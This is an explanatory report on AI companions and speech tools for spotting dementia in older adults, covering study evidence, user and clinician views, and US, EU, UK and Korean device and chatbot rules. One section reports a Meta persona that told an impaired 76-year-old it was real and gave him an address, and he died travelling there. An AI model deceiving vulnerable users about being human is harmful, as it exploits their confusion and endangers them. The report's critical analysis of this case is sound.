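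There was no control group, so new medicines or more help from family could explain the changes, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that talking about one's own life exercises a brain network involved in memory. But 63 calls of a minute and a half come to about 95 minutes of conversation, which is very little to improve memory in people with dementia. Familiarity with the test is at least as likely an explanation. The fall in depression is easier to believe, since a regular call may cheer up someone who lives alone, though at least one author is affiliated with Naver Cloud.

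Since everyone in the study had dementia, it could not have shown whether the calls tell people with dementia from people without it.

*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (2025) describes a broader service in Pyeongchang, a mountain county in South Korea. The service gave 100 frail older people a smart speaker from SK Telecom, a phone company with an employee on the research team. The speaker asked simple questions every day and flagged anyone who went three days without answering. Participants could say "Help me" to reach an emergency centre. A separate automated system phoned each of them five times in six months to ask about their health and everyday abilities, and staff reviewed the sorted answers every month.

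The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the AI companion would lighten the load on family caregivers. The average burden score fell from 17.1 to 16.2 out of 88, a change small enough to be due to chance. There was little room to improve, because a score below 21 already counts as little or no burden. Caregivers felt less strongly that they were the only source of support. The older people's depression, anxiety and quality of life improved a little, but the study had no control group.

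The Pyeongchang study came close to testing whether its system could detect decline. The researchers excluded 59 candidates for cognitive impairment, yet 59 of the 100 people they enrolled scored 3 or below out of 5 on the Mini-Cog, which the study counted as cognitive dysfunction. They had this test for everyone enrolled, along with six months of speaker use and repeated questions about daily abilities. But the study doesn't report how many people the calls flagged as getting worse, or whether those people had declined. The only alarm it reports on is the "Help me" command, which was triggered three times, each time by a speech recognition error.

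A randomised trial run by Seoul National University could settle part of this. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, says that clients of four welfare centres got either usual care alone or usual care plus AI calls twice a week for 12 weeks. The calls ran on SK Telecom's NUGU platform, not CareCall. The trial enrolled 400 participants and was due to end in March 2026. The registry entry has no results, and the researchers intend to publish by March 2027.

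The trial's main outcome is loneliness. The trial is registered as double-blind, but participants know whether a machine has been calling them twice a week, which could influence their answers to the loneliness questionnaire. The researchers also measure cognition with a questionnaire before and after, which may show whether the calls affect cognition but not whether they can detect a decline. They excluded people whose cognitive impairment made communication difficult.

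*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies published up to March 2026. Only eight were randomised, and none of those had a low risk of bias on any outcome. Robots featured in 24 studies and text chatbots in 12. CareCall was the only service that worked by voice alone. The review seems to treat Kang and colleagues' study as a randomised trial, because it lists the study's fall in depression among the results of "three randomized trials". Readers should discount the claim that telephone services have some of the strongest controlled evidence.

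The better trials in the review tested other things. In a trial of 66 people with mild to moderate dementia, those who used a social robot gained 3.9 points on a 30-point cognitive test. In another, 274 caregivers in 43 countries reported less depression and burden after a month with an automated education program. In a third, nursing-home residents received a companion robot, and their symptoms got worse after it was taken away. This is a concern for any service that depends on a yearly budget or a start-up's survival.

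The evidence on loneliness is thin. Chan and colleagues note that studies rarely measured it. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled eight studies with 611 people, none lasting longer than 12 weeks. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) reports that a meta-analysis of the same size found no significant fall in loneliness, based on three trials with 190 people. Research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that an empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, but his participants were healthy adults with no cognitive impairment. In a study by Omidi and colleagues, eight people with early dementia tried MindTalker, a companion based on GPT-4, for about a month. They liked the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation.

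| Evidence | Loneliness | Burden on carers | Detecting cognitive decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues: CareCall, 80 people, no control group | No (depression only) | No | No |
| Pyeongchang programme: 100 people, no control group | No | Yes, no clear change | No |
| Seoul National University: 400 participants, randomised | Yes, results not yet published | Care workers' workload, results not yet published | No |
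| Chan and colleagues: review of 40 studies | Rarely | Yes, reduced in one large trial | Outside its scope |

### From conversation to measurement

The best argument for using AI companions to detect cognitive decline is that they can compare how a person talks now with how that person talked before. A man who has always been terse won't look impaired if the software has a record of how he usually talks. To rely on this comparison, developers need to show that changes in conversation accompany changes in cognition, which requires testing the same people's cognition more than once.

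*Dementia risks identified by vocal features via telephone conversations* (2021) describes an older programme in Hachioji, Japan, that made automated calls to residents every weekday for one to two months. On the first day, the system gave a standard telephone test of cognition. It also asked people to talk for a minute about something ordinary, such as what they had done the day before, and the researchers used vocal features to predict dementia risk. Because residents took the cognitive test only once, the programme could link their voices to their cognition at the start but couldn't show whether their voices changed as their cognition did.

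Good conversation design can make cognitive decline harder to measure. When CareCall asks whether someone is still taking the medicine for their back, it supplies a fact they would otherwise have to remember. This makes the call kinder, but a person with failing memory can get through it by saying yes.

Software can also keep a conversation going when it recognizes few of the words. Chan and colleagues cite a system with two robots that got about 78% of words wrong but still held conversations averaging nearly 13 minutes. A long conversation is therefore weak evidence that the transcript is accurate, and a classifier that looked for odd word choices in this system's transcripts would mostly find transcription errors.

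Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, built and tested ARC, a voice assistant that ran on GPT-4o, a model newer ones have since replaced. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 used it for three days. Each of its six session types had a list of steps to complete. In the session on memory and thinking, ARC carried out about 95% of the steps in the session's structure. In the session on physical wellness, it covered only about 54% of the components taken from established treatments, though the conversations read well. If a companion skips its question about managing money one month, the missing answer could look like a change in the person.

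Users rated ARC's tailoring to their health at almost 4 out of 5, but its replies were only very slightly closer to the user's own information than to that of other participants. Users' impression that a companion is personalized therefore doesn't guarantee that it is keeping track of their information.

Frequent contact also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a service called 30,000 healthy people twice a week and wrongly flagged 1% of calls, a far lower rate than most speech classifiers achieve. Each round of calls would produce 300 false alarms. If the errors fell at random, about 65% of users would have at least one within a year, because the chance of 104 calls without one is 0.99^104, or about 35%. Real errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with an accent the software handles badly. A developer could reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in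 a row, but warnings would then come later.

### What patients, families and clinicians want

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening*, interviewed 36 people in seven Chinese cities: 24 people aged 60 or over who had some reason to think about their memory, seven family caregivers and five clinicians. All of them watched a video of software giving a cognitive test and then described how they'd want it to work. Nobody had used such a system for long, so these are expectations that may change with use of a real product.

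Most liked the idea of a test at home or in a community clinic. Hospitals were far away and crowded, and some said a doctor's white coat made them nervous. One man had refused testing, although both he and his family had noticed a decline, because he didn't want to lose face in front of his children.

Older participants and clinicians disagreed about how kind the software should be. Older participants wanted comfort and encouragement when they made mistakes, and one thought it should let him try again after a careless error. Clinicians accepted the need for warmth but pointed out that a second attempt changes the result. One suggested a phrase like those experienced examiners use to acknowledge that a question is hard before moving on. The pressure to be kind is even stronger for a companion than for an examiner, because people can stop talking to it whenever they like.

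They also disagreed about how often to test. Clinicians recommended testing people at risk every six to 12 months. Some participants wanted monthly, weekly or even daily tests, and one hoped that practising the same test would raise her score. Patients and families were also eager for an immediate diagnosis, while clinicians thought software should never give one and should only advise people to see a doctor.

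The hardest disagreement was over who should hear bad news. Older participants tended to want their family to know first, so that relatives could help them cope. Caregivers were reluctant to tell the person being assessed. One clinician said that when results are very poor, staff usually tell the patient they did fine and tell the family the truth. A companion that did the same would keep results from its user, which some participants said they would prefer. One woman said, "If the test results are bad, I'd rather not be aware," and another had torn up her results.

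Few of the older participants worried about privacy. One said that answering test questions didn't involve anything private, and a caregiver called it "just some quiz". That view is reasonable for a test someone sits down to take, but much less so for a device in the living room. A younger caregiver objected to software collecting information about her or anyone else nearby.

Viranda and colleagues asked about privacy in more detail, having 80 participants rate from 1 to 7 how comfortable they would be with different uses of seven kinds of information. The average was 5.50 for the AI using the information to personalise support, 5.28 for sharing it with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing it with care partners such as relatives. Participants were most comfortable with the use of demographic facts (5.89). They were less comfortable with the use of two kinds of information that a speech-based detector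 would need, voice recordings (4.90) and what they had said while reminiscing (4.59).

The differences between recipients are small, and the study's design may explain part of them. Participants answered the questions about sharing on the second day and the questions about the AI's own use on the third, when they were more used to the AI. They were volunteers from Prolific with good everyday cognition, and almost nine in ten had already used a chatbot. The researchers had told them that only the research team would see their data. The questions did not mention detecting decline, and someone who is happy for an assistant to remember her sleep problems may feel differently about software that uses her stories to judge whether she is developing dementia.

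### The Meta chatbot case

The makers of the services above at least expect their users to be old or impaired, but millions of people use general chatbots whose makers don't assume this.

In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey. He had had a stroke several years earlier, his thinking had declined, and he had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he began chatting with "Big sis Billie", an AI persona created by Meta, and the messages turned flirtatious. He repeatedly asked whether she was real. The chatbot assured him that she was, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York City.

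In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and set out to catch a train, although his family tried to stop him. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death. Reuters found that the persona was still flirting with users four months after he died.

The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but it scrolled off the screen after the first few messages. A single notice is a weak safeguard for anyone and close to useless for someone who can't remember it. Naver faced the same problem with CareCall and decided against a reminder on every call because it thought that would spoil the conversation. Instead, an official explains the service when someone signs up, and the software is meant to avoid any remark that implies it has a body. If a user asks its age, it replies that it is an AI and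 doesn't have one.

A chatbot that noticed a user was confused could change its tone or suggest calling a relative. But it would miss some impaired users and flag some unimpaired ones, as every tool in the earlier sections does, and it would have to assess the cognition of everyone who sends a message. A persona that never claimed to be human and never proposed a meeting would have been safer for Wongbandue, whether or not anyone had noticed that he was confused.

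## Rules for medical devices, wellness products and chatbots

US medical device law probably doesn't cover a chatbot like the one in the Meta case. The law applies to products whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and Meta offered the persona as someone to talk to. Intended use also largely determines how much evidence the maker of a memory test or an AI companion needs before selling it. Products with identical software can therefore fall under different rules if their makers describe them differently.

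FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains how the agency determines a product's intended use. Staff consider how the product is designed and sold as well as what the maker claims, so a disclaimer alone doesn't determine the intended use. For example, if a company advertises an AI companion only as a friend, but the device sends families a monthly chart of how often their mother struggled to find a word, the chart is evidence of a purpose that the advertising leaves out.

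The FDA has three main routes for reviewing a device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove that the device is safe and effective in its own right. For most other devices that need review, the maker files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no existing device to be compared with, the maker can file a De Novo request, which creates a new category if granted. Many low-risk devices go through none of these routes.

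### The US rule on computerised cognitive tests

The FDA created the category "computerized cognitive assessment aid" for Cognivue in 2015, after a De Novo review that took almost two years. The federal rule, eCFR's *Computerized cognitive assessment aid*, defines it as a prescription device that uses a person's scores on a set of tasks to assess their current cognitive function. Other valid ways of measuring that function must already exist. The device does not identify whether someone has a disease, and its maker cannot intend it for diagnosis, either alone or alongside other tests.

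Most of these tests no longer need FDA review before sale. The exemption took effect on 11 July 2017, when FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2017) listed the devices that could skip the 510(k), as Congress had instructed in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Exemptions From Premarket Notification for Class I and Class II Devices* (2019) added the exemption to the text of the rule in December 2019.

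The FDA argued that other controls, such as manufacturing standards, gave enough assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that makers would avoid fees and paperwork. Manufacturing standards help ensure that every copy of a test runs the same software, but not that the cut-off is in the right place. The rule requires makers to validate their software and analyse its hazards, but the maker of an exempt test doesn't send that work to the FDA before selling it. The better argument for the exemption is that a clinician prescribes the test and can check a surprising score with another one. Doctors also use paper tests without asking for FDA review.

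The exemption doesn't apply to a test "intended for diagnostic assessment of specific diseases or conditions" that also relies on visual cues, auditory cues or use of the hand. Nearly every cognitive test relies on at least one of these, so in practice the exemption depends on whether the maker claims to diagnose something. This restriction is odd because the category's definition already rules out diagnostic devices. A company that wanted to say its test detects Alzheimer's disease might find that its product didn't belong in the category.

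The two FDA documents also word the exception differently. The 2017 notice limits the exemption to aids that are "not intended for diagnostic assessment" and that rely on those cues. A diagnostic test that used none of them would be exempt under the current rule but not under the notice. The difference would affect few real products, but developers who rely on the exemption should work from the current text.

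Two other limits matter more for AI. First, the category covers scores on cognitive tasks, and software that listens to an ordinary check-up sets no tasks. Second, under section 882.9 of the same regulations, a device loses the exemption if it has a new intended use or works by a different fundamental scientific technology from devices already on sale. A tablet test with fixed scoring rules fits the exemption easily, but a chatbot interview scored by a language model is much harder to fit. The maker has to make the initial judgment, because the FDA does not have to review an exempt product before it goes on sale.

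### What the label must contain

The rule requires the labelling of every cognitive assessment aid, exempt or not, to include:

- a summary of any testing that shows how the device interprets cognitive function
- a warning that the device does not identify the presence or absence of a diagnosis
- a warning that it is not a stand-alone diagnostic
- the people and settings it is intended for
- any instructions that technicians must give patients about taking the test

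The testing summary has to cover harmful effects, sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive values, repeatability, how the maker chose the cut-offs, and construct validity. This is most of what a doctor would want to know, but the rule requires it only "if available". A company could therefore leave out sensitivity if it never measured it, but would have to report the result if a careful study found that its test missed half of impaired people.

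The rule doesn't require results by age, sex, language, education or ethnic group, so a maker can comply fully without knowing whether its test works equally well across these groups. A reviewer can ask for more, or insist on a limitation in the labelling, but exempt tests have no reviewer. Cognivue went through review, and its labelling carries a limitation for people with less than 12 years of education.

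FDA's *Product Classification* describes Cognivue's type of device as a screening aid for adults aged 55 and over that can also monitor changes in cognitive function over time. The Cognivue study didn't cover this second permitted use, because it retested participants after only a week or two, too soon to show whether the device detects a real decline.

### How a listing came to look like a review

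Readers can easily mistake an FDA exemption for an endorsement, as with CognICA, a five-minute iPad test from Cognetivity Neurosciences. In October 2021, Cognetivity (2021) announced that the test had been "Granted FDA Clearance". According to the first sentence of the same release, the FDA had reviewed the company's 510(k) submission and found that CognICA met the requirements for a "Class II Exempt Medical Device", which is a device that doesn't need clearance.

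The trade press mostly repeated the headline. Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears Potential Cognitive Screening Test Delivered Digitally* (2021) and FDAnews' *Cognetivity Neurosciences Gets FDA's 510(k) Clearance for Cognitive Assessment* both reported a clearance. *Cognetivity's Integrated Cognitive Assessment Device Completes US FDA Registration* (Reinhard, 2021) described the test as registered, cleared, approved and exempt.

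The FDA uses the product code PKQ for cognitive tests that need review and PTY for exempt ones. In copies of the agency's data, RegDataLab's *PKQ — Computerized Cognitive Assessment Aid Class II* lists three authorisations, for Cognivue, a military test battery called ANAM, and Cantab Mobile, but not CognICA. Innolitics' *PTY · Computerized Cognitive Assessment Aid, Exempt* shows no cleared devices, as expected for exempt tests. RegDataLab isn't entirely reliable on authorisations, since it counts Cognivue's De Novo authorisation as a 510(k) clearance.

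Most likely, Cognetivity sent in a submission and the FDA replied that the product didn't need one. If so, the agency decided which category CognICA belonged to, and its reply is no evidence that staff checked the test's accuracy. Cantab Mobile, by contrast, did go through review. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* records that the agency received that submission in May 2016. The agency cleared the device in January 2017, six months before the exemption took effect.

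The confusion matters because the news coverage also included claims about how well the test works. Med-Tech News quoted the chief executive on the value of "this mark of certification" and reported that CognICA avoids cultural and educational bias and has no learning effect when people repeat it. Bias and learning effects are known weaknesses of cognitive tests, and a maker would need good studies to support these claims. A doctor who read them beside the words "FDA clearance" could reasonably assume that the agency had seen such studies.

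A review of one model doesn't automatically cover the next. In AccessGUDID, the US government's public device database, the entry for the older Cognivue desktop model gives the number of the 2015 review (*DEVICE*). The entry for Cognivue Clarity, the version in the Bio-Hermes study, has the exempt code and no premarket submission number (*DEVICE*, 2020). AccessGUDID also lists a test battery from the company Neurotrack under the exempt code. A clinic can look up any product this way in a few minutes, and should do so before treating "FDA listed" or "FDA registered" as evidence of accuracy.

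### Software that advises doctors

Congress has also excluded decision support software from the definition of a device if the software meets four conditions. It must not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a device that acquires signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information about the patient and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

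The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Under its earlier guidance, software that produces a risk score didn't qualify for the exclusion, but Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the agency removed that language. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency also won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

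These changes help tools that read medical records. Under the old wording, the probability that the Passive Digital Marker calculates would have been a reason to classify it as a device. Software like this can now reasonably be argued not to be a device, provided doctors can check the reasons it gives for a flag. Checking is harder if a language model writes those reasons, because it may invent them.

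Speech tools are more likely than tools that analyse written notes to count as medical devices. A voice recording that software analyses for pitch or timing is probably a "signal", so a system like Mount Sinai's, which analyses speech during check-ups, would probably be a device. A system like Mass General Brigham's, which analyses the notes from the same kind of appointment, might not be. The patient's situation is nearly identical in both cases, because software has flagged a possible memory problem without a test.

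Software can also come back under review if it makes predictions. Innolitics' *De Novo Classification Request for BrainSee* describes a separate, prescription-only category for software that combines several kinds of clinical data to estimate how likely a person with MCI is to progress to dementia within a set period. Doctors must use such software alongside other evidence.

The decision support exclusion applies only to software for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still cover software for patients and caregivers. Software could therefore be excluded from device law when it sends a warning to a patient's doctor but covered when it sends the same warning to her daughter.

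### Wellness products and companions that notice changes

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains that US law also excludes software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The agency's policy is not to enforce device rules for other wellness products that meet two main tests, which Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* gives as having a wellness purpose and posing little risk. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists acceptable claims, including helping people relax, manage stress or keep a healthy weight.

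The January 2026 version of this policy is broader than the last one. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that it now covers wearable sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if the results are only for wellness, create no safety risk and don't replace an authorised device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued both January guidances without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

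Companions for older people make claims on both sides of the line. Going by the wording of the law, their likely status is:

| What the maker claims | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|
| Keeps the user company and suggests activities | Wellness product |
| Tells the family if the user skips meals or stops answering | Probably not a device, since neither is a disease |
| Notices changes in memory or thinking | Disputable, but probably a device if sold to detect decline |
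| Detects early signs of dementia | Device |
| Delays decline in people with MCI or dementia | Device, because this is a claim to treat a condition |

The third row is the difficult one. The FDA's 2025 briefing weakens the argument a maker could make that everyone's memory varies, that its product never mentions a disease, and that a companion which tells a daughter her mother seemed muddled is only doing what a neighbour would. The briefing's category of digital mental health "diagnostics" includes any device intended to contribute to assessing, evaluating or monitoring a patient, even if it doesn't deliver a diagnosis. Most families who pay for a device that watches an 82-year-old's memory are also worried about dementia in particular, and the maker knows this.

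The neighbour comparison is fair for a single remark. It is weaker when a company sells the ability to notice signs of decline as a feature, because families may then assume that no warning means no problem. They have less reason to assume this of a neighbour, who never promised to keep watch.

A companion that counts as a medical device would also be hard to classify. It doesn't give users a battery of tasks, so it doesn't fit the rule written for Cognivue. Makers can list cognitive assessment software in the US database under a standard international term, as Cognivue did, but the term excludes "real-time home-monitoring of dementia patients". The maker would probably need to file a De Novo request with clinical evidence of a kind not yet published for any companion in the previous section. Calling the product a wellness aid and avoiding the word "dementia" is much cheaper, so the law gives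 makers a reason to be vague about the function that most needs testing.

### The 2025 advisory meeting and what followed

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. According to the agency's briefing, it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind. The agency wanted advice on how rules should differ between software that a clinician supervises and software that works alone.

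Dementia was peripheral to this discussion. The briefing defines mental illness broadly enough to include disturbances in cognition, but its examples are conditions such as anxiety, depression, autism, addiction and schizophrenia. But the FDA team responsible for digital mental health diagnostics also handles cognitive tests, so its thinking is relevant to both.

Gupta (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation by an assistant director of that team, set out what evidence different kinds of diagnostic device might need:

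| What the device does | Evidence it may need |
|---|---|
| Measures the severity of symptoms | Accuracy, precision and stable results on repeated measurement |
| Helps to diagnose a condition | How it fits with existing assessments, and how clinicians would interpret it with other information |
| Tracks symptoms over time | Data from following people, showing that it reliably detects meaningful changes |

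This is a better guide for developers than the rule for cognitive tests. It separates diagnosis from monitoring, and Gupta also asks developers to define their reference standard, meaning how they will establish the clinical truth. New devices might need a plan for checking performance after sale. The risks he lists include over-reliance on the software and delayed diagnosis. But these were considerations for a discussion and are not binding.

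*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from a company that sells a wellness app, reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026 and still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen also writes that nothing public followed the committee's advice, but on 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical device. The FDA asked for views on assessing risk, evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards.

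The FDA's proposed framework for generative AI medical devices would judge a device on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). An AI companion that sends a weekly summary to a nurse who knows the patient would be fairly low risk. One that told its user directly that she was showing signs of dementia would score high on both scales.

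The Chamber, which represents American businesses, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to make clear that software outside the legal definition of a device stays outside it. That would leave the wellness boundary for companions unchanged. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients and healthcare providers as well as manufacturers. A discussion paper doesn't change any rule, so the law described above still applies to dementia chatbots in the US.

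### Checks after sale

Once a device is on the US market, its maker must report certain harmful events and product faults to the FDA. Doctors, patients and families can report problems voluntarily. This works reasonably well for devices that break. FDA's *TPLC*, the agency's record of problems with the reviewed type of cognitive test, contains one report, from 2025. It lists problems with smoke, labelling and product quality, and the patient had no symptoms.

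One report doesn't mean that these tests rarely give wrong results, because wrong results are hard to notice. Someone whom a test wrongly clears has no reason to complain, and by the time their dementia is obvious, nobody is likely to connect it with a ten-minute test two years earlier. Someone who is wrongly flagged may never learn of the mistake. To find these errors, somebody would have to follow up a sample of results with a proper examination, and the rule for cognitive tests doesn't require that.

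If a maker replaces the language model inside a product with a newer one, the product's published accuracy may no longer apply. For devices that go through review, a maker can agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA, which sets out in advance what the maker may change and how it will check the result. The agency suggests in its briefing that such plans could be particularly useful for generative AI. Exempt tests and wellness companions don't go through review, so their makers can change the model at any time without such a plan.

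### The European Union

EU law is stricter than US law about cognitive tests. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess devices, must check it before sale. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support, so a tablet test or record reader that needs no review in the US would usually need a clinical evaluation and a notified body's certificate in the EU. The maker must also keep gathering evidence after sale and, for class IIa, update a safety report at least every two years.

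A CE mark still doesn't prove that anyone outside the company has checked a product. Makers of class I devices generally declare their own compliance, and software that was in class I under the previous law can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if it meets certain conditions. Med-Tech News described CognICA's CE mark as "European regulatory approval", but the mark alone doesn't show who, if anyone, examined a product.

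The EU's AI Act adds three duties that matter here. The first, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to. The ban seems meant to prevent harms such as a chatbot persona persuading an impaired man to travel to meet it. Regulators would still have to show that the system exploited his impairment, and the ban might not cover a chatbot that flirts in the same way with everyone.

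The second duty, in force since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act's preamble adds that providers should take account of age and disability if they intend the system for people in those groups. This is helpful for AI companions aimed at older people, but the Act doesn't say how often to remind someone who forgets this.

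The third group of duties applies to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Their makers must use representative data, declare the system's accuracy, provide for human oversight and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups of people. This last duty comes close to requiring subgroup results, which the US rule doesn't mention. As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check which date is in force.

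### The United Kingdom and South Korea

Great Britain still regulates devices under rules based on older EU directives. Much diagnostic software falls into class I, so its makers can declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move such software into higher classes, and since June 2025 it has required makers to monitor their devices more closely after sale. The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. A companion chatbot without medical claims falls mainly under consumer protection and data protection law, neither of which addresses whether it can recognise cognitive decline.

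AI care calls are already routine in South Korea. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices. Naver explains CareCall at sign-up, which seems to fit the idea of advance notice, even if the user has forgotten the explanation by the first call.

A separate Korean law, the Digital Medical Products Act, has applied since January 2025. It covers digital medical devices and creates a middle category for products that support health without being medical devices. Neither the US nor the EU has a comparable category in its device law. This category could suit an AI companion that reports on sleep and meals, but claiming to detect dementia would still make the product a medical device.

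### US state laws on therapy and companion chatbots

Several US states have passed laws that apply whether or not a chatbot is a medical device. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. It also forbids therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. This provision comes closest among these laws to covering chatbots that assess a user's mind, but it applies to therapy. A companion chatbot that offers conversation rather than therapy is probably outside it, even if it tracks the user's memory.

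New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. The law probably covers devices like ElliQ, which the state gives to older residents. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and every three hours during a long one.

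New York's reminder is better than one that scrolls off the screen, but three hours between reminders is a long time for somebody who forgets within minutes. The rule would also have barred Naver from leaving reminders out of its calls.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. A person with dementia may be misled when a reasonable person would not be. The law provides extra protections, including regular reminders, only for children. Neither California's law nor New York's requires operators to detect confusion in adult users, or to provide evidence for claims that a companion chatbot can detect it.

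### What each type of system must prove

The table compares the main types of system. "Probably" marks a judgment from the wording of the rules, where a regulator could decide otherwise.

| System | US, before sale | US, after sale | EU, before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet test that makes no diagnostic claim | No FDA review. The maker validates its own software, and the label gives accuracy figures "if available" | Maker reports certain harms and faults | Clinical evaluation, usually checked by a notified body |
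| Test that claims to diagnose a specific disease | FDA review of evidence for that claim | The same, plus any conditions the FDA sets | Clinical evaluation, checked by a notified body |
| Speech classifier that flags possible dementia | Probably a De Novo request with clinical testing | Probably also a plan for monitoring performance | Clinical evaluation, checked by a notified body |
| Record reader that advises doctors | Nothing, if it meets the four conditions for decision support | Nothing under device law | Clinical evaluation, usually checked by a notified body |
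| Companion sold for company or wellness | Nothing | Nothing under device law; some states require notices and a self-harm procedure | No proof of accuracy; users must know it is AI |
| Companion sold to detect cognitive decline | Probably a De Novo request, with data showing that it detects real change | Probably also a plan for monitoring performance; state chatbot laws may apply too | Clinical evaluation, checked by a notified body |
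| General chatbot | Nothing | Nothing under device law; state companion laws may apply | No proof of accuracy; users must know it is AI |

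## Oversight when one system is both companion and examiner

Lawmakers did not write any of these rules for systems that act as both companion and examiner. Device law deals with the accuracy of an assessment, and the new chatbot laws deal mostly with disclosing that the chatbot is a machine. Neither settles what duties a company has to someone who confides in a product every day while the same product assesses her memory.

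Researchers have already built systems that act as both companion and examiner. *Automatic detection of cognitive impairment in elderly people using an entertainment chatbot* (2024) describes a program that chats with older people about news they like, asks them questions about it, and compares their answers with the correct ones. People without impairment did up to five times better, and a classifier that used the text of the chats was more than 80% accurate. The paper calls the monitoring "transparent", which seems to mean that users don't notice a test. *Welzijn.AI* (van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025) describes a prototype from the Netherlands that ran on Meta's Llama 3.3. It talks with older people about mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and mood, turns their answers into scores from 1 to 5, and also analyses pitch and how well the person keeps to a topic. *Building a companion*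 (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that ElliQ, a tabletop companion, can carry out health screenings for a user's doctors if the user wants it to.

### How the two jobs conflict

*Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* (Simon, Evans and colleagues, 2022) examines an invented case set in 2030. Janice is 77 and lives alone. Her daughter Maggie buys her a smart speaker that compares her speech with her own past speech and with other users'. After a year of alerts, Maggie takes the speaker's report to the doctor, signs Janice up for monitoring of her bank account and hires a care worker. A family would hope for much of this, but Janice never sat down for a test, and the story leaves it unclear whether she agreed to be tested.

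Combining the roles isn't wrong in itself, since family doctors also befriend the people they examine. But a patient in a clinic knows when they are being examined and can refuse, and the doctor has a duty of confidentiality. Anything a person says to a companion can become evidence. Simon and colleagues point out that guardianship cases are civil, so a court could use what Janice told her speaker as evidence of impairment. People may also tell a companion more than they would tell an examiner. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), a study of people who care for relatives with dementia, one participant was more open with an AI than with a human and expected the privacy of a therapy session.

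Clinicians interviewed by Hu and colleagues warned that kindness can also spoil the measurement. Some of the older people wanted to hear remarks such as "you are performing well compared to your peers" even after frequent mistakes. An examiner who said this to be tactful, as a friend might, would be giving a false result. Help doesn't have to ruin a test, however. Examiners give cues as part of the Free and Cued Selective Reminding Test, and a companion could similarly give hints in a fixed order and log how many the person needed. The makers described earlier haven't reported doing this.

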